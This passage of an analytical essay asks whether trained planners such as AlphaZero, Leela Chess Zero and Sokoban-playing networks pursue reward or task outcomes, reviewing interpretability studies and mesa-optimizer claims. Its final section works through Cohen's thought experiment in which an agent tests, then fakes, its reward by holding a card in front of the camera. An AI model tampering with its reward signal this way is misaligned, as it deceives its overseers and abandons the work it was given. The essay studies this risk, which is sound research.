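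We also can't tell what a planner seeks from how much it searches. AlphaZero examines about 80,000 chess positions per second, while the 2016 version of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, examines 70 million. Stockfish scores positions by adding up features such as material and king safety, with weights tuned partly by hand and partly automatically. It relies on search far more than AlphaZero does, yet the score it maximizes is much closer to a proxy for winning than to a reward.

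It is also hard to separate the search's contribution to AlphaZero's skill from the network's. The network learned its move probabilities by imitating the search, and it learned its values from games played using the search. If we switch off the search after training, it still influences the network's play through what the network learned.

Turner could insist that only search on actual reward counts. AlphaZero would then qualify mainly near the end of a game, when many of its lines reach a final position. MuZero would never qualify, though it plays about as well. But this criterion would distinguish two ways of computing a move, whereas Turner defines a reward optimizer by what it chooses when it can't have both reward and task completion. The amount of search on reward might help predict that choice, but neither program ever faces it in chess or Go.

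### Does search correct the values towards reward?

Branwen's argument has a mathematical basis. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this type of search converges to the minimax value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly.

But a real search is far from that limit. With about 30 legal moves per position, there are 900 ways to play one move and one reply, which is more than a search of 800 simulations can cover. In a match with one minute per move, AlphaZero can examine about 4.8 million positions, but there are 24.3 million possible sequences of five moves, counting both players. The search reaches the end of a chess game along only a small fraction of lines, so most of the correction has to come from training, where the first term of the loss moves v towards actual results.

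Training may leave errors too. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) point out in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* that strong play is not necessarily perfect. They study the gap in Connect Four and Chomp, where a program's play can be checked against exact answers. MuZero has a further limit because even an endless search would find only the best plan according to its learned model. In Atari, searches much longer than those used in training slightly lowered its scores. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that search helps less in Atari than in Go because the model is less accurate.

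Turner questions convergence proofs in general, because they require an agent to explore far more than any real agent would. He imagines a huge reward for taking drugs on the other side of the world. Value iteration, a method that repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbors, would eventually send the agent there. A real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. This objection is weaker for chess, where a search can try a terrible blunder without losing anything, and stronger against applying Branwen's argument to agents outside games.

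The cache comparison fits the network's move probabilities better than its value output. Training makes p resemble π, so the move probabilities are close to a stored copy of the search, but in board games the value output learns from the results of finished games. A cache also returns exactly what the full computation would, whereas a network estimates outputs for positions not in its training data and may make the same error across a whole class of them.

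Suppose Branwen is right about all of this, and an AlphaZero with unlimited time follows every line to the end. It would give up any number of pieces to win, so it can't be seeking captures, which counts against Turner's suggestion that AlphaZero might seek them. But the number at the end of each line is still z, so the equivalence argument for closed games applies to this search too. Branwen's argument therefore doesn't count against Turner's other suggestion, that AlphaZero might seek to win.

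A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) extends this argument to model-free learners. In the example, the rewarded option changes from time to time. A simple policy-gradient method trains a network to switch options after enough failures, say five, that a change is more likely than bad luck. According to the contributor, the network has learned an inner planner that optimizes reward, much as AlphaZero does with its tree search. If so, the network is also like AlphaZero in that its behavior doesn't show whether it seeks reward or task outcomes. Each failure is both a step on which the option didn't work and a step without reward, so a network seeking working options would switch at the same moment as one seeking reward.

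### Is the learned value the real target?

The view that planners aim at their learned values describes the code most accurately, especially for MuZero, whose search in board games uses no other source of value. But it only identifies which number the search uses. A driver following a wrong map is still trying to reach her town, even though she ends up somewhere else. Similarly, if v overrates a type of blocked position by 0.2, AlphaZero will steer towards such positions and win less often than it predicted. A planner seeking reward and a planner seeking to win would both do this if they had the same faulty estimate.

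Moves alone can't even show that a planner is using a value at the end of each line. *Optimal Rewards Versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* compares two ways to help a planner that can't search to the end, which are evaluating the last position on each line, as AlphaZero does, and changing the reward function. The paper shows that, in many agents, some reward function leads to behavior equivalent to that produced by any given evaluation.

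The potential-based bonuses from the previous section show how this can work. Suppose a planner looks two moves ahead, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, and picks the line with the highest v(s₂). Now remove the evaluation and reward each move by how much it raises v. The total for a line is

[v(s₁) − v(s₀)] + [v(s₂) − v(s₁)] = v(s₂) − v(s₀).

Since v(s₀) is the same for every line, subtracting it doesn't change the planner's choice. We can therefore say that the planner seeks positions with high learned value, or that it seeks a reward for improving its position. We could read the code to find out which calculation it performs, but that wouldn't tell us whether v matters to it as a forecast of reward or of winning.

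### Winning and winning by more

Branwen also noted that Go programs based on tree search are well known for giving up territory to make a win safer when they are ahead and taking big risks when they are behind. He explained that the search passes back only wins and losses, so the margin doesn't affect its choices. This fits Silver and colleagues' description of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as optimizing the probability of winning.

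The effect is clearest when a program is behind. Suppose a safe move gives it a 2 percent chance of winning by one point, and otherwise it loses by two. A gamble gives it a 15 percent chance of winning by five points, and otherwise it loses by forty. A program that maximizes its chance of winning would choose the gamble. A program that maximizes its expected margin would choose the safe move, which has an expected margin of 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 2 = −1.94 points, compared with 0.15 × 5 − 0.85 × 40 = −33.25 for the gamble.

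A program that takes the gamble is therefore not trying to maximize its margin. This is evidence about its goal, because territory usually accompanies winning and a network could have learned to pursue territory instead. But as with the half-point win in the previous section, the program could be seeking either the win or the reward for it.

Designers can also train a Go program with the number of points it wins or loses by as the reward. If training succeeds, this program will take the safe move. Changing the reward changes what the program plays for, but it also changes which outcome is rewarded, so the different play doesn't prove that Go programs seek reward. When this program protects its score, it could be seeking the points on the board or the reward that the training program computes from them.

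## What does lookahead inside chess networks show about their goal?

Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search, so its presence is not evidence of what training produces. Lookahead that nobody programmed might be better evidence, and researchers have found some in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off the engine's tree search and studied the network alone, which computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass. The network plays well even without search. On the chess site Lichess, a bot using a slightly smaller Leela network and no search reached ratings above 2600. But the network studied had learned to predict the choices of a search program, so predicting those choices is a third possible goal, alongside reward and task outcomes.

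### Finding future moves in the network

For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) wanted positions where lookahead would be useful. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller network gave at most 10 percent probability to each move the player had to find, Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 percent, and the opponent's reply was easy for the small network to guess. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives mate on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so these are the first, second and third moves.

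Leela's network has 15 layers, and each layer has a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. This let the researchers test how much a single square matters, using a method called activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, for example one with an extra pawn that spoils the winning move. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the second run into the first, and measured how much probability the winning move lost. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the small network, so that simple visual cues would be unlikely to explain the result.

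They measured how much each patch lowered the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. They also patched every other square except the altered one and the first move's target. Patching the most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

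In networks of this kind, components called attention heads carry information between squares, and one head, L12H12, stood out. In this head, a single number controls how much information the first move's target square takes from the third move's target square. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

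Other heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece. Jenner's team counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that the rook would attack. When the researchers blocked this flow in the heads for the piece that made the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested, all with lines longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

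Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier whose only input is the network's activations. It predicted the third move's target square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which lookahead was likely, so their results can't show that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they don't claim that it does. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original set, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

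### Does the network plan or recognize patterns?

Strong human players often spot a sacrifice at a glance because they have seen the pattern before. Leela's network might also have stored many patterns, and a stored pattern could include the square where the follow-up move lands. The importance of h4 therefore does not by itself show that the network plans.

The experiment with the piece heads is harder to explain this way, because its effect depended on which piece would make the third move, as we would expect if the network were computing what a rook on h4 could do. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the lookahead extends to the fifth move and, faintly, to the seventh. L12H12 also seems to respond to the same arrangement of target squares whether it occurs early or late in a line. We would not expect this reuse if the network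 had only memorized positions. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which suggests that the network compares the two lines.

Some of the evidence points to pattern matching, though. The head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate. When the first three moves go to three different squares, no single head makes much difference. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies also had little direct effect, which would be odd if the network worked through a line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish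 true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and proposes testing such networks on chess with slightly different rules.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network with a different method in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its computation into many small components, called features, and traced which ones raise or lower the probability of a given move. In one case they found the same kind of lookahead. They also found that the network's top two moves in a position rely on largely separate features, with an average overlap of 7 percent among the hundred most influential for each. This fits Cruz's picture of a network that considers several moves in parallel, but a network could also consider moves in parallel by recognizing several patterns at once.

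Even if a later experiment showed that the network works out the mate on h4, we wouldn't know its goal, because seeking checkmate and seeking the reward for it require the same lookahead.

A component that responds to good positions also wouldn't show whether the network seeks reward or a game result. Lin and colleagues report one feature that is active mostly when the network predicts a value above 0.8 and another active mostly when it predicts one below −0.8. But like AlphaZero's v, this value could stand for the expected result or the expected reward.

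### What the network learned to predict

Jenner and colleagues studied a network trained by supervised learning, in which a training program supplies the right answers and adjusts the network to match them. The answers came from searches run by an earlier Leela model. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes training targets like AlphaZero's, with the move probabilities trained to match each move's share of the search's visits and the value output trained to match the game's final result.

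For the moves, the loss is again −Σ π(a) log p(a), with π from the search and p from the network. Suppose the search gave 90 percent of its visits to a sacrifice and 10 percent to a quiet move. A network that gives them 80 and 20 percent has a loss of 0.36, and one that gives them 20 and 80 percent has a loss of 1.47. The loss is the same whether the player went on to win or lose. So the direct training signal for the moves was a prediction error, and the network got no reward for winning. AlphaZero chooses its moves by search, however, while Jenner's team took the most probable move straight from the network.

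The same lookahead fits three goals. The network may be predicting what the search would play, so it has to find the mate on h4 because the search would. It may be trying to win, or it may be seeking a reward for winning. The first reading is closest to what the training program measured, but a training signal, whether a prediction loss or a reward, doesn't determine what a network ends up pursuing.

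### When the network finds the winning move and plays another

Sandmann's team found a way to read out the move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after any given layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer chooses the winning move but the final output doesn't. When they repeated Jenner's experiments on these puzzles, they still found lookahead, though some of the effects were smaller. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solves.

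In most forgotten puzzles, the network replaces a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe play, so they shifted the activations in a late layer to reduce the weight the network gives the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Lookahead can therefore find the right move without determining what the network plays, which makes it risky to infer a goal from lookahead.

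In forgotten puzzles, the network's value output puts its chance of winning at 21.6 percent on average before the first move, and 75.6 percent once the winning move is on the board. So the network underrates the position until the winning move is played. An agent that wanted to win but misjudged sacrifices would make the same mistake, which points to misjudgment rather than a goal of safety as a proxy for winning.

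Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network, which gave a mate in one a probability of only 28.8 percent. When they removed one of White's own pawns, which seemed irrelevant to the mate, the probability rose to 91.7 percent. They traced the error to features that put too much weight on defense.

Forgotten puzzles can't show which of the three goals the network has, because in nearly all of them the same move serves all three. Sandmann's team ran each puzzle through the search used in training, and the search gave the winning move 93.1 percent of its visits on average. A good predictor of the search, a player who wants to win and a player who wants the reward for winning would all choose that move.

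But predicting the search and winning can require different moves in ordinary chess, because searches make mistakes. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, the training search preferred a different move from the puzzle's solution, although Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins. A perfect predictor of the search would repeat its mistake there instead of playing the solution. We can't use these 49 positions to determine whether Leela is more like a perfect predictor or a perfect player, since forgotten puzzles are by definition ones that the network gets wrong. A fair test would collect the search's mistakes without regard to what the network plays. If the network often found wins that the search had missed, that would be evidence against the prediction reading, but it would not help us choose between winning and reward, because no chess position can separate those two.

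### Would a network look ahead without any reward?

If training without any reward signal also produced lookahead, finding lookahead in a network couldn't by itself indicate that the network seeks reward. Leela comes close to this case because it learned its move probabilities through a prediction loss. But its value output learned from game results and shares most of the network with the move output, so those results arguably act as a reward and shape the lookahead.

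Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks that avoid this problem. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish to produce about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move. Their main networks learned only to predict these estimates. These networks never played games during training and received no rewards or game results. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The largest network solved 95.4 percent of a set of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 88.6 percent for a Leela network choosing moves without search.

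Jenner and colleagues think these networks may also look ahead internally. But they ran their experiments on Leela, as did Cruz, Lin and colleagues, and Sandmann and colleagues, so none of their results show whether these networks do.

The same methods could provide a test. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict Stockfish's best move directly, and these output a probability for each move, as Leela does. A researcher could select puzzles that such a network solves but a much smaller one does not, alter the boards slightly, and patch the activations one square at a time. If patching the third move's target square had a far larger effect than patching the others, and a probe could predict the third move from the activations, the network would show the same signs of lookahead as Leela.

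A negative result would be harder to interpret. Leela computes each move's score from the two squares the piece moves between, which is why Jenner and colleagues looked for information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. Ruoss's networks don't have this design and might store future moves somewhere else. Even if they had no lookahead, this would suggest only that learning from game results helps produce it, and Leela could still be using its lookahead to win.

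A positive result would also have a limit. Because Stockfish estimates the chance of winning, a network trained on its estimates could look ahead either to predict Stockfish or to win. But the network would have learned to look ahead without ever receiving a reward.

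## What does planning inside Sokoban networks aim at?

Leela's network learned its moves by predicting a search, so its lookahead might serve prediction rather than winning. Networks that play Sokoban avoid this complication because they learn from reward alone. Some of them still plan dozens of moves ahead, and researchers have worked out much of how one network does it. This network should be one of the best places to find out whether a trained planner seeks reward or the task outcome, if looking inside it can tell us.

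### The network and its training

Guez and colleagues call their design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory is laid out like the board. The most studied version has three layers, each storing 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square. To update a number, the network combines values from that square and its neighbors using a small table of weights called a kernel, so most information spreads across the board one square at a time. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and a smaller network then turns the last layer's channels into move probabilities and a value estimate. The memory carries over to the next move.

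Guez and colleagues compared this model-free design with several networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm. After the same amount of training, one of these networks, the Value Iteration Network, solved 56 percent of the test levels, while the DRC solved 99 percent.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) reproduced this result in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their network is the one from the first section, which earns 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 per step. It has 1.29 million weights and trained for two billion steps on 900,000 levels. It then solved 99.3 percent of ordinary test levels, 76.6 percent of a medium set and 42.8 percent of a hard set. A network with more than twice as many weights but no memory solved 97.9 percent of the ordinary levels and 26.2 percent of the hard ones.

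### Time to think

Guez and colleagues identify planning by behavior. They expect a planner to cope with unfamiliar levels, learn from little data and play better with more time. Researchers give the network more time by showing it the opening board several times before letting it move, and the network updates its memory each time.

With six of these thinking steps, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' network solved 81.3 percent of the medium levels, up from 76.6 percent without them. It solved an additional 6.9 percent of the levels but failed 2.2 percent that it had solved without the steps. On levels that it solved only with the steps, it placed the first three boxes later than it had without them, and the fourth box earlier. This suggests that the network had been placing the easy boxes too soon and blocking the others.

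The network also gains time to compute by sometimes walking in a loop. It touches no box and ends up where it started, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues counted 13,702 of these loops on the medium levels, most of which began in the first five moves. Giving the network six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the network went on to make exactly the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained versions of the network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these networks stood still instead of walking in loops.

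Pacing can raise a network's average return, even though it lowers the return on attempts that would have succeeded anyway. Suppose a network solves a level in 40 steps three times out of four, for a return of 10. Otherwise it places three boxes and runs out of time after 120 steps, for a return of 3 − 12 = −9. Six steps of pacing reduce the return on a solved attempt to 9.4 but don't change the return on a failed attempt, which lasts 120 steps anyway. The average return without pacing is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 9 = 5.25, and pacing increases it if the chance of solving the level rises from 75 percent to more than about 77.5 percent. So a network that aimed for reward would pace when its first plan was poor, and so would one that aimed to finish the level.

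### Plans that researchers can read and change

Better play after extra time doesn't prove that a network plans, since other kinds of computation might also benefit from the time. Bush, Chung and colleagues therefore looked for plans inside a DRC they had trained themselves (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them.

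They trained probes to predict whether and from which direction the player will next step onto each square, and whether and in which direction the player will next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. With just 160 weights, a probe has little capacity to compute the answer itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the picture of the board instead.

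When the researchers drew the answers on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew during the first few moves, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. Sometimes the network dropped a blocked route or assigned a box to a different target. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used similar probes to study pacing. On a measure that counts both missed and wrongly predicted moves, plans scored 51 percent at the start of a loop, compared with 68 percent at similar moments outside loops. The plans then improved faster during loops than at other times.

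To test whether the plans control the moves, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then changed its memory, marking squares on the short route as ones the player would never enter and adding an arrow at the start of the long route. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer they changed. In levels where a box could go either way, the method worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 4 to 34 percent.

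The network acts on its plans, but these experiments don't show what the plans are for. It took a longer solution because the researchers had changed its plan, so this isn't evidence that it would give up reward by choice. In a nearly empty level, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues imposed a route for four steps and then stopped interfering. The network switched to a shorter route. A player seeking more reward would do this, and so would one trying to finish sooner.

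### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how the weights of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' network produce its plans. Individual channels store the plans, so the researchers could read them without probes. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. In a path channel for pushing boxes right, a high number on a square means the network will push a box right from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. The network can therefore plan to push one box right from a square and, later, another box down from the same square.

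It builds a plan in four ways, which overlap in time:

1. Starting: some kernels respond to the colors on the board, and place positive values next to boxes and targets.
2. Extending: other kernels lengthen these beginnings square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor continuing straight over turning.
3. Pruning: walls and other obstacles produce negative values. If a path runs into a wall, the negative values spread back along it and erase it, so that another path can grow.
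4. Choosing: if two directions compete for the same square, each one suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. The researchers call this winner-takes-all.

The network then works out where the player must stand to make the pushes, and selects the next move.

In one large level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction, continued straight on, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative values spread back to the junction, and a path then grew along the other branch and met the path coming from the box. When the researchers repeated the level but forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

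They also tested how much the network depends on its path channels. Before each update, they erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves, so the network had to rebuild it from the current board. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the gap.

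In another test, they edited channels to change the move the network was about to play. The table compares the success of these edits with that of earlier probe-based edits.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes and player together | 88.1% |
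| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the player | 53.2% |
| Box directions found by probes | 82.5% |
| Player directions found by probes | 20.7% |

The player's path channels score low partly because the score includes cases where the player is pushing a box, and the channels don't affect the next move in those cases. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks, each trained from a different random start.

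This is a much fuller account than anyone has of Leela's network. It describes where a plan starts and how the network chooses between two plans, so we can compare that method of choosing with the reward function.

### Does the network care how long a solution takes?

If the player never pushes a box off a target, the return for solving a four-box level in N steps is

4 + 10 − 0.1N = 14 − 0.1N.

A 40-step solution has an undiscounted return of 10, and a 70-step solution has one of 7. Training used a discount of 0.97, which penalizes slow solutions more heavily. At the first move, the bonus of 10 is worth about 3.0 (10 × 0.97³⁹) if it arrives on the fortieth step and about 1.2 (10 × 0.97⁶⁹) if it arrives on the seventieth.

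A planner that ranked plans by return would value longer plans less, other things being equal. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the values in the path channels do not reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter path anyway, because paths grow only a few squares at a time and a short one tends to connect its box to a target first. A winner-takes-all mechanism then suppresses the alternatives.

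The researchers used this to make the network choose badly. They built a level where a box could reach its target by a path of 7 squares or one of 13, and before the first move they wrote all but the last two squares of each path into the network's memory. The network completed both paths and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with a higher value. When the researchers instead left out three squares of the longer path and two of the shorter, the network chose the shorter. They conclude that it prefers the plan closest to completion, whatever its total length.

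The longer path takes six more pushes, which add 0.6 in step penalties. So the network chooses plans by a rule that differs from the reward function it trained on. One could take this as evidence that the network doesn't seek reward, since a reward-seeker would have taken the shorter path.

But the result comes from a single level, and from a memory that the network would not normally have. In ordinary play, a path of 13 squares is seldom nearly complete at the same time as a path of 7. The network may prefer short solutions and find them by choosing whichever path it finishes planning first. If so, the head start that the researchers gave the longer path would make the network choose it, even though the network still prefers short solutions.

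Even if the network is indifferent to path length, that wouldn't show whether it seeks reward or the task outcome. The task outcome in Sokoban includes the number of steps, so an agent that wanted the level finished quickly would have chosen the 7-square path over the 13-square one, as would an agent that wanted the most reward. An agent that wanted the level finished, however long it took, would be indifferent between the two paths. So would an agent that wanted the rewards for boxes and for finishing but didn't care about the step penalties.

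The network's behavior after a fatal mistake also fits both readings. In one medium level, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues watched it push a box onto a target in a way that left another box permanently stuck. It could no longer finish the level, but it pushed the remaining two boxes onto targets and then stayed mostly still. An agent that cared only about finishing levels would have had no reason to place those boxes if it knew the level was lost. Placing them earned the network 2 points of reward, but it also put two more boxes on targets, which is the outcome those points reward. As with the draws in chess, we can learn from this choice how the network values partial success, but not whether it values the boxes or the points.

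### Can a network seek a reward that it never sees?

The network receives only the picture of the board and its own memory, not the reward. Its plans start at boxes and target squares, so the obvious description is that it searches for ways to get boxes onto targets.

The mechanism supports this description. The network applies only simple weighted sums between the picture and the path channels, and the researchers could combine these sums into a single kernel. A target square can therefore start a path directly, without the network first estimating what the target is worth. AIXI, by contrast, chooses between actions by predicted reward, and would stop pursuing any square it no longer expected to bring reward.

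However, the Sokoban network's value output predicts future reward even though the network never receives reward as an input. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that a simple probe could recover almost all the variation in this output from the network's memory. Reward in Sokoban depends only on what happens on the board, so a network that receives the board as input has all the information it needs to compute the reward. The lack of a reward input therefore doesn't prevent the network from seeking reward.

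It is less clear that the value output influences the plan. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. They think their probe was indirectly counting the squares the player would step on, a number that almost fully determines the return. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* suggests that the value output works similarly, by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the network forms a plan first and then estimates its return. This would also explain why path length affects the value output but not the choice between a 7-square and a 13-square path. Neither group traced the value output through the weights as closely as the plan, so this part of the account is tentative.

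The path channels are another possible place to find a reward estimate. The researchers who studied them compare them to a Q function, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. Positive values spread from targets and negative values from obstacles, as they would in an estimate of return. But the researchers also note that the values do not account for step penalties or discounting, and that the competition between directions has built-in biases. In one level, the network favored pushing the box down first over pushing it right first, though both paths would have brought the same reward.

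A better reply is that the agent gets reward for pushing boxes onto targets, so an agent that sought reward and knew the rules would also start its search at the targets. It might at first have represented reward separately, but if boxes on targets always bring reward, training could replace the two steps from target to reward and from reward to plan with a single step from target to plan. The finished network would then contain the kernels that the researchers found.

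This reply weakens the argument for outcome-seeking without removing it. Suppose that half of all reward-seeking networks had a separate reward step that guided their plans and that researchers could find, and that no outcome-seeking network had such a step. Failing to find one would then double the odds of outcome-seeking, for example from three to one to six to one. I made up these numbers, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show how a network's structure, unlike game records, can shift the odds if the two kinds of agent would tend to have different structures.

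The Sokoban network would play on unchanged if a programmer switched off the reward, but this does not show that it seeks the outcome rather than the reward. A clerk who keeps coming to work during a month when the payroll system has secretly failed may still be working for the money. To learn whether she cares about the money or the work, we would have to tell her about the failure. Similarly, we could learn which the network seeks only if the board showed that the reward no longer followed the outcome, as it could in a suitably modified Sokoban.

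The kernels are more informative about proxies. In the first section's level with blue targets and a useless pink alcove, the network would probably start paths from the alcove, because the kernels that start paths respond to color. We can predict this because target squares and pink squares can differ in the network's input. But the input is the same whether or not a target still gives reward, so the kernels that respond to targets can't respond differently in the two cases.

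### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, partly because such a system's goal might differ from the one its designers trained it on. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims the Sokoban network shows that some agents are mesa-optimizers, citing the network's planning process and learned value function.

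The claim has a good deal of support. The paper lists four components of a search algorithm:

- a way to represent states;
- a model of which states can follow which;
- a rule for what to explore next;
- a value function for choosing between plans.

The path channels represent the future positions of boxes. The kernels that extend paths encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative values at walls rule out pushes that the game doesn't allow. The preference for straight lines helps determine which paths the network explores first. Bush and colleagues found that their DRC also formed plans in situations it never met in training, on boards with extra boxes and targets and when walls appeared or disappeared during play. We would not expect a network that had merely memorized solutions to do this.

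The value function is the weakest part of the case that the network is a mesa-optimizer. According to the paper, the strength of the path channels serves as the value function, but this strength depends on which path connects first, how straight stretches build it up, and a fixed bias between directions. A textbook optimizer scores its options and picks the highest-scoring one, whereas this network tends to settle on the first path that works. The network is a mesa-optimizer if any search for a way to reach a goal counts as optimization, but the evidence is much weaker if an optimizer must compare complete plans by how well they achieve the goal.

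The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. Switching matters because the order in which the boxes are pushed often decides whether a level is solvable. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a level where the network endlessly tries to put two boxes onto the same target. A plan for either box would make sense alone, but together they can't solve the level. In this case, the network behaves more as if it were looking for a target for each box than optimizing for a finished level.

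Even if the network is a mesa-optimizer, it could be optimizing for reward or for getting boxes onto targets, since the term covers both. The paper says that the learned value function differs from the training reward by leaving out the step penalty, and calls this difference benign. But either a reward-seeker or an outcome-seeker could have learned to ignore the step penalty.

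## When would a reward-seeking planner act differently from an outcome-seeking one?

In Sokoban, the program that computes the reward runs outside the grid, so no push can alter it. But if a robot moves real boxes around a warehouse and a camera counts the boxes on their targets, the robot can act on the camera, its cable and the computer that adds up the reward. For example, it could also earn reward by sticking a photograph of a finished warehouse over the lens. A robot that wants reward may prefer to do this, while one that wants boxes on targets has no reason to.

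### The box and the camera

Cohen and colleagues ask what a planner would conclude if it had to learn where its reward came from. In their thought experiment, which Cohen and Hutter retell in The Conversation, a magic box accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the image as its reward. The agent doesn't know in advance how its actions affect its reward.

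The agent can explain its past rewards with a box model, in which reward equals the number on the box, or a camera model, in which reward equals the number the camera sees. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further than the camera from the agent's own computation. Both models fit every past reward as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. A better measure of what the designers want wouldn't resolve this ambiguity, since the magic box already measures that perfectly.

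Suppose the agent starts 90 percent confident in the box model and 10 percent confident in the camera model. It then receives a thousand rewards that both models predicted with certainty. The likelihood ratio is 1 each time, so the agent's confidence in each model stays the same.

Suppose the planner has 100 steps left and can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it works on improving the world, the box shows 0.6 at every step and the camera reads 0.6. If it holds up the card, the camera reads 1, but the box shows 0.2 because the planner has to neglect its work. It could also hold up the card for one step, see what reward it gets, and then choose.

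| Plan | Total reward on the box model | Total reward on the camera model | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hold up the card throughout | 20 | 100 | 28 |
| Test for one step, then choose | 59.6 | 100 | 63.6 |

The agent does best by running the test, even though it thinks the camera model is probably wrong. With n steps left and a probability p for the camera model, the test gains 0.4n if the camera model is right and loses 0.4 if it is wrong, so it is worth running whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.1, the agent needs more than nine steps left, so one that cared only about its next five rewards would keep working. Cohen similarly says in the interview that testing is pointless if one model is a billion times as likely as the other and only five rewards matter, but obviously right if the models are comparably plausible and the test sacrifices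 little reward.

Because the reward travels through the camera, the test can only end with the agent receiving a 1, where the box model predicted 0.2. The agent abandons the box model and holds up the card from then on.

An agent that wanted a good world would judge the plans by the number on the box. For this agent, working throughout is worth 60 and testing first is worth 59.6, whatever the test reveals, so it has no reason to run the test. The two kinds of planner would therefore already differ in whether they wanted to test where reward comes from. Running the test wouldn't prove that a planner seeks reward, because an outcome-seeker might want the same information for another purpose, such as predicting how further training would change it.

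### Which planners does the argument cover?

Cohen's full argument ends in catastrophe, and he sets out six assumptions behind it in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it knows when information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the box model as far more plausible than the camera model.
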